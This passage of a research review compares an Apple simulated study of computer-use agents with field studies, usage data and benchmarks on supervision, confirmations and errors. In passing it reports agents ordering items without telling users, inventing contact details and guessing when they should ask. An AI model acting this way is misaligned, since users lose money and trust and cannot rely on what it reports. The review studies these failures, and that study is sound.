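| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, but at least half of the supervisors fell for each of the last three dark patterns. If the recordings showed the same pauses as the earlier test, stopping to ask the user often didn't help.

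Supervisors also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the dark pattern. They were watching a recording, so they lost nothing by ending it. Someone who really wanted the product would have more reason to let the agent carry on, so the results probably overstate how effective supervision would be in everyday use.

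Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." P13 had a similar worry about missing another product, and here it happened while people were watching the agent.

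These results qualify the Apple finding that seeing the cursor helps users stay in control. The cursor shows what the agent chose, but it doesn't show why and can draw attention away from what the agent passed over. Thirteen of the 22 participants said they had to work out the agent's reasons for themselves, which supports P19's request for an explanation whenever the agent makes a decision. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, so putting the explanation in a separate panel can cause people to miss things.

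### A person's speed and a person's mistakes

The wizard probably also worked faster than many agents. For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) read 1,850 Reddit posts, kept the 221 that described problems with real agents operating graphical interfaces, and interviewed 14 other people who had used such agents. One Reddit user waited one or two seconds for every click and scroll, which "felt like swimming through molasses". Another said the agent took more than two hours to do a task they could have done in three minutes.

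The Apple sessions may therefore overstate people's patience. They also left out the cost of running an agent. Users of some agents pay by the amount of text and images the model processes, and one interviewee's agent used up what he had paid for by retrying a step it couldn't complete. A user who pays for each retry has more reason to interrupt the agent than a study participant who receives a gift card.

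The scripted errors, which included wrong dates and a loop, closely resembled errors in real use. One Reddit user asked an agent to search for flights on the 19th and 26th, and it selected the 18th and 27th. In a spreadsheet task, an agent repeatedly selected columns that were "off by one". An interviewee described an agent that kept clicking into something and backing out for a very long time, and another described one that kept opening and closing the settings menu in search of an item it couldn't find.

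But real agents also failed in ways that the wizard didn't imitate. One invented LinkedIn information and email addresses. Another clicked the wrong thing during a long screen recording and lost all the footage. A third broke off a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. An agent might also fill in the word "example" if a user hadn't given an address.

Someone planning believable errors probably wouldn't think of the last two. Users can't tell what an agent will do next when it suddenly starts looking at holiday photos, so the Apple study probably understates how much errors damage trust.

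Zhang and colleagues can't show how common these failures are. Their search terms included "mistake" and "fault", so they were bound to find failures, and many posts describe what people feared rather than what happened. One person, for example, worried that an agent might delete everything on their computer.

### Whose money was it?

Cheng and colleagues don't say whose account or card the wizard used on the rental site, whether the wizard completed the payment, or whether the customer-service chat reached a real employee. The account was most likely not the participant's, because the wizard controlled the browser from another room. If the chat did reach an employee, the social risk was more real than the monetary one, which could help explain why participants were stricter about the agent contacting people.

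Participants in a simulation have no money to lose, so they could act less cautiously than they would with a real agent. They could also ask for more confirmations than they would want in practice, because they won't have to deal with them.

People who use agents on their own accounts do ask for confirmations. Zhang's interviewees said they watched the agent closely, stepped in when something looked risky, and insisted on approving sensitive actions. Some kept the agent on a separate device or didn't use it for confidential documents. They had reason to be careful, since one Reddit user reported that an agent had ordered two items without telling them.

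The same interviews show the drawbacks of asking too often. One person had to pass a check for bots every time the agent booked tickets. Constant requests for confirmation made the agent so slow that people felt they might as well do the task themselves. Another person wanted the agent to ask only at critical points. This supports P5's preference for a single pause before the final click.

Tang's participants were reluctant to let an agent spend money even though the shops and personal details were fictional. One said, "I don't want this agent to help me with shopping. Because it's my money." People evidently bring their everyday feelings about money into a simulation, which gives some support to the Apple findings on payments. But their reluctance in a simulation doesn't show what they would approve when they are in a hurry.

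Shome's participants didn't have to buy anything, but some tasks required a login, and one person didn't want to give the agent their Google account details. So people using a commercial agent for the first time can also want to limit what it can access, as the Apple participants did.

### What people hand over in practice

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they show what people choose to delegate when nobody has given them a task. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed requests to the agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. According to *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy site, the researchers came from Harvard and Perplexity and had access to hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions.

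Personal use made up 55 percent of the requests to the agent, professional use 30 percent and education 16 percent. The researchers sorted the requests into 90 kinds of task, and the ten most common made up 55 percent. By subject, productivity and learning together accounted for 57 percent. Travel was among the subjects that made up the other 43 percent, so booking a holiday home is a less typical use of an agent than readers might assume from the Apple study's scenarios.

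This broadly matches what people say they would delegate. Tang's participants were happy to let an agent look up information, fill in forms and find settings. Participants in the Apple study were most relaxed about low-risk tasks. But the categories are too broad to test the findings on risk. "Productivity" could mean summarising a document or sending an email to a client, and the percentages don't show how many requests ended in a payment or a message.

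Over time, users also moved from subjects such as media and travel to more intellectually demanding ones. The holiday task may therefore be closer to what people first try with an agent than to what they keep using it for. A single session can't show whether people who later hand over serious work would check the agent less because they know it better, or more because they have more to lose.

Comet's design also limits the comparison. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the technical and safety features of agents on the market, says that Comet carries on by itself once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations. People who use Comet may keep purchases away from it, or may not have thought about the issue, so using it doesn't necessarily mean they have decided they don't need confirmations.

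Like the Apple participants, many Comet adopters (28 percent) worked in digital technology. People in richer and better-educated countries were also more likely to use the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that agents connect to, likewise reports that Comet is used mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. A sample of engineers, designers and product managers therefore represents early users of agents better than it represents the general public. The sample bias will matter more as agents reach people who didn't seek them out.

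### Do agents still make these mistakes?

Computer use agents have improved a lot since the Apple team planned its sessions, so the scripted errors are already partly out of date for short tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark published in June by XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports that the model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, an older test with simple desktop tasks. A typical task in the original version of that test takes a person about two minutes, which is probably about as long as a task in the Apple study. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also describes specialised phone agents as having reached a "saturation point" on simpler tasks within a single app.

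The new benchmark has 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It has to read a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, look for evidence of the order in an inbox and a bank account, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks, or earned 54.8 percent of the available points with credit for partial success. Stronger models have come out since June, so these figures cover only the models available then.

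The agents usually failed because they forgot conditions the user had stated, missed new information, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. They seldom failed because they couldn't operate the software. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

The Springfield task is therefore still realistic, because agents still guess when they should ask. The wrong dates are also still realistic, but a forgotten condition is a more likely cause than a misplaced click. Highlighting each click would help a user catch a misplaced click, but not a condition that the agent forgot 200 steps earlier. The gap between partial and full success also suggests that many runs end with most of the work done and something wrong, which makes a silent error hard to see.

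The loop now seems less typical, though people in the TaskVM study still saw a live model get into retry loops. The Apple script also had nothing like an email that changes the task halfway through, so it can't show whether people would notice an agent missing one.

Some newer agents do part of their work without a visible cursor. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that clicks and types on the desktop but can also run text commands to inspect files or process long documents. Participants in the Apple study valued seeing where the agent clicked, but they would learn little from this about a command that changes 50 files at once.

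Benchmarks are also a poor way to study how people react to agents. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a program with limited knowledge of the task plays the user when the agent asks for information. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses the same program for authorisation. This can show whether the agent asks, but not whether a person would read the question, be annoyed by it, or approve the request without thinking.

An agent's average success rate also doesn't show whether it would complete the same task every time. Suppose an agent succeeds on 83.5 percent of tasks on average. If it has the same 83.5 percent chance on every task, it will get a given task right five times in a row only 41 percent of the time (0.835 to the power of five). If it instead always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, it will get 83.5 percent of tasks right five times in a row. A real agent could fall anywhere between these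 extremes.

This matters if people relax about small payments after a few successes, as P11 expected. An agent that fails about one time in six has a 58 percent chance of getting its first three orders right. If three successes were enough for people to relax, more than half of its users would stop worrying while it still failed regularly. In the Apple study, each person saw one scripted correct run, so the researchers couldn't observe how confidence builds over repeated successes, or what happens when the fourth order is wrong.

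### How the main findings hold up

In this table, "supported" means that people said or did something similar with a working agent or a recording of one, not that most users would. "Simulation only" means none of the studies described here tested the finding with a working agent.

| Finding from the Apple study | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users want to see the agent's actions but won't watch all the time | Supported | Pu and colleagues recorded people leaving the tab while an agent worked |
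| The agent should explain its decisions but not every click | Supported | Most of Tang and colleagues' participants had to guess the agent's reasons; some of Shome and colleagues' found detailed logs overwhelming |
| Users can easily miss silent errors | Supported | Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies often accepted wrong answers |
| Users want to approve payments | Supported | Zhang and colleagues' interviewees insisted on confirming sensitive actions |
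| Users want to limit what the agent can reach | Supported | Some people kept agents on separate devices or didn't want to share a login |
| The agent may guess when little is at stake | Contested | Apple participants disagreed, and some of Tang's wanted to choose even an ordinary product themselves |
| The agent should show a plan first | Contested | Apple participants disagreed, and He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that users can misjudge an agent with a plausible plan |
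| Users interrupt a stuck agent and redirect it | Contested | Guo and colleagues' participants took over from looping agents, but many of Shome's didn't notice that Operator had frozen |
| The agent should always hand over before contacting someone | Simulation only | Pochampally and colleagues' students wanted the agent to ask before sending an email, which is a weaker demand |
| Users forgive errors more readily in exploratory tasks | Simulation only | Participants predicted this about themselves |
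| Users want less explanation on sites they know | Simulation only | Participants relied on imagined examples |
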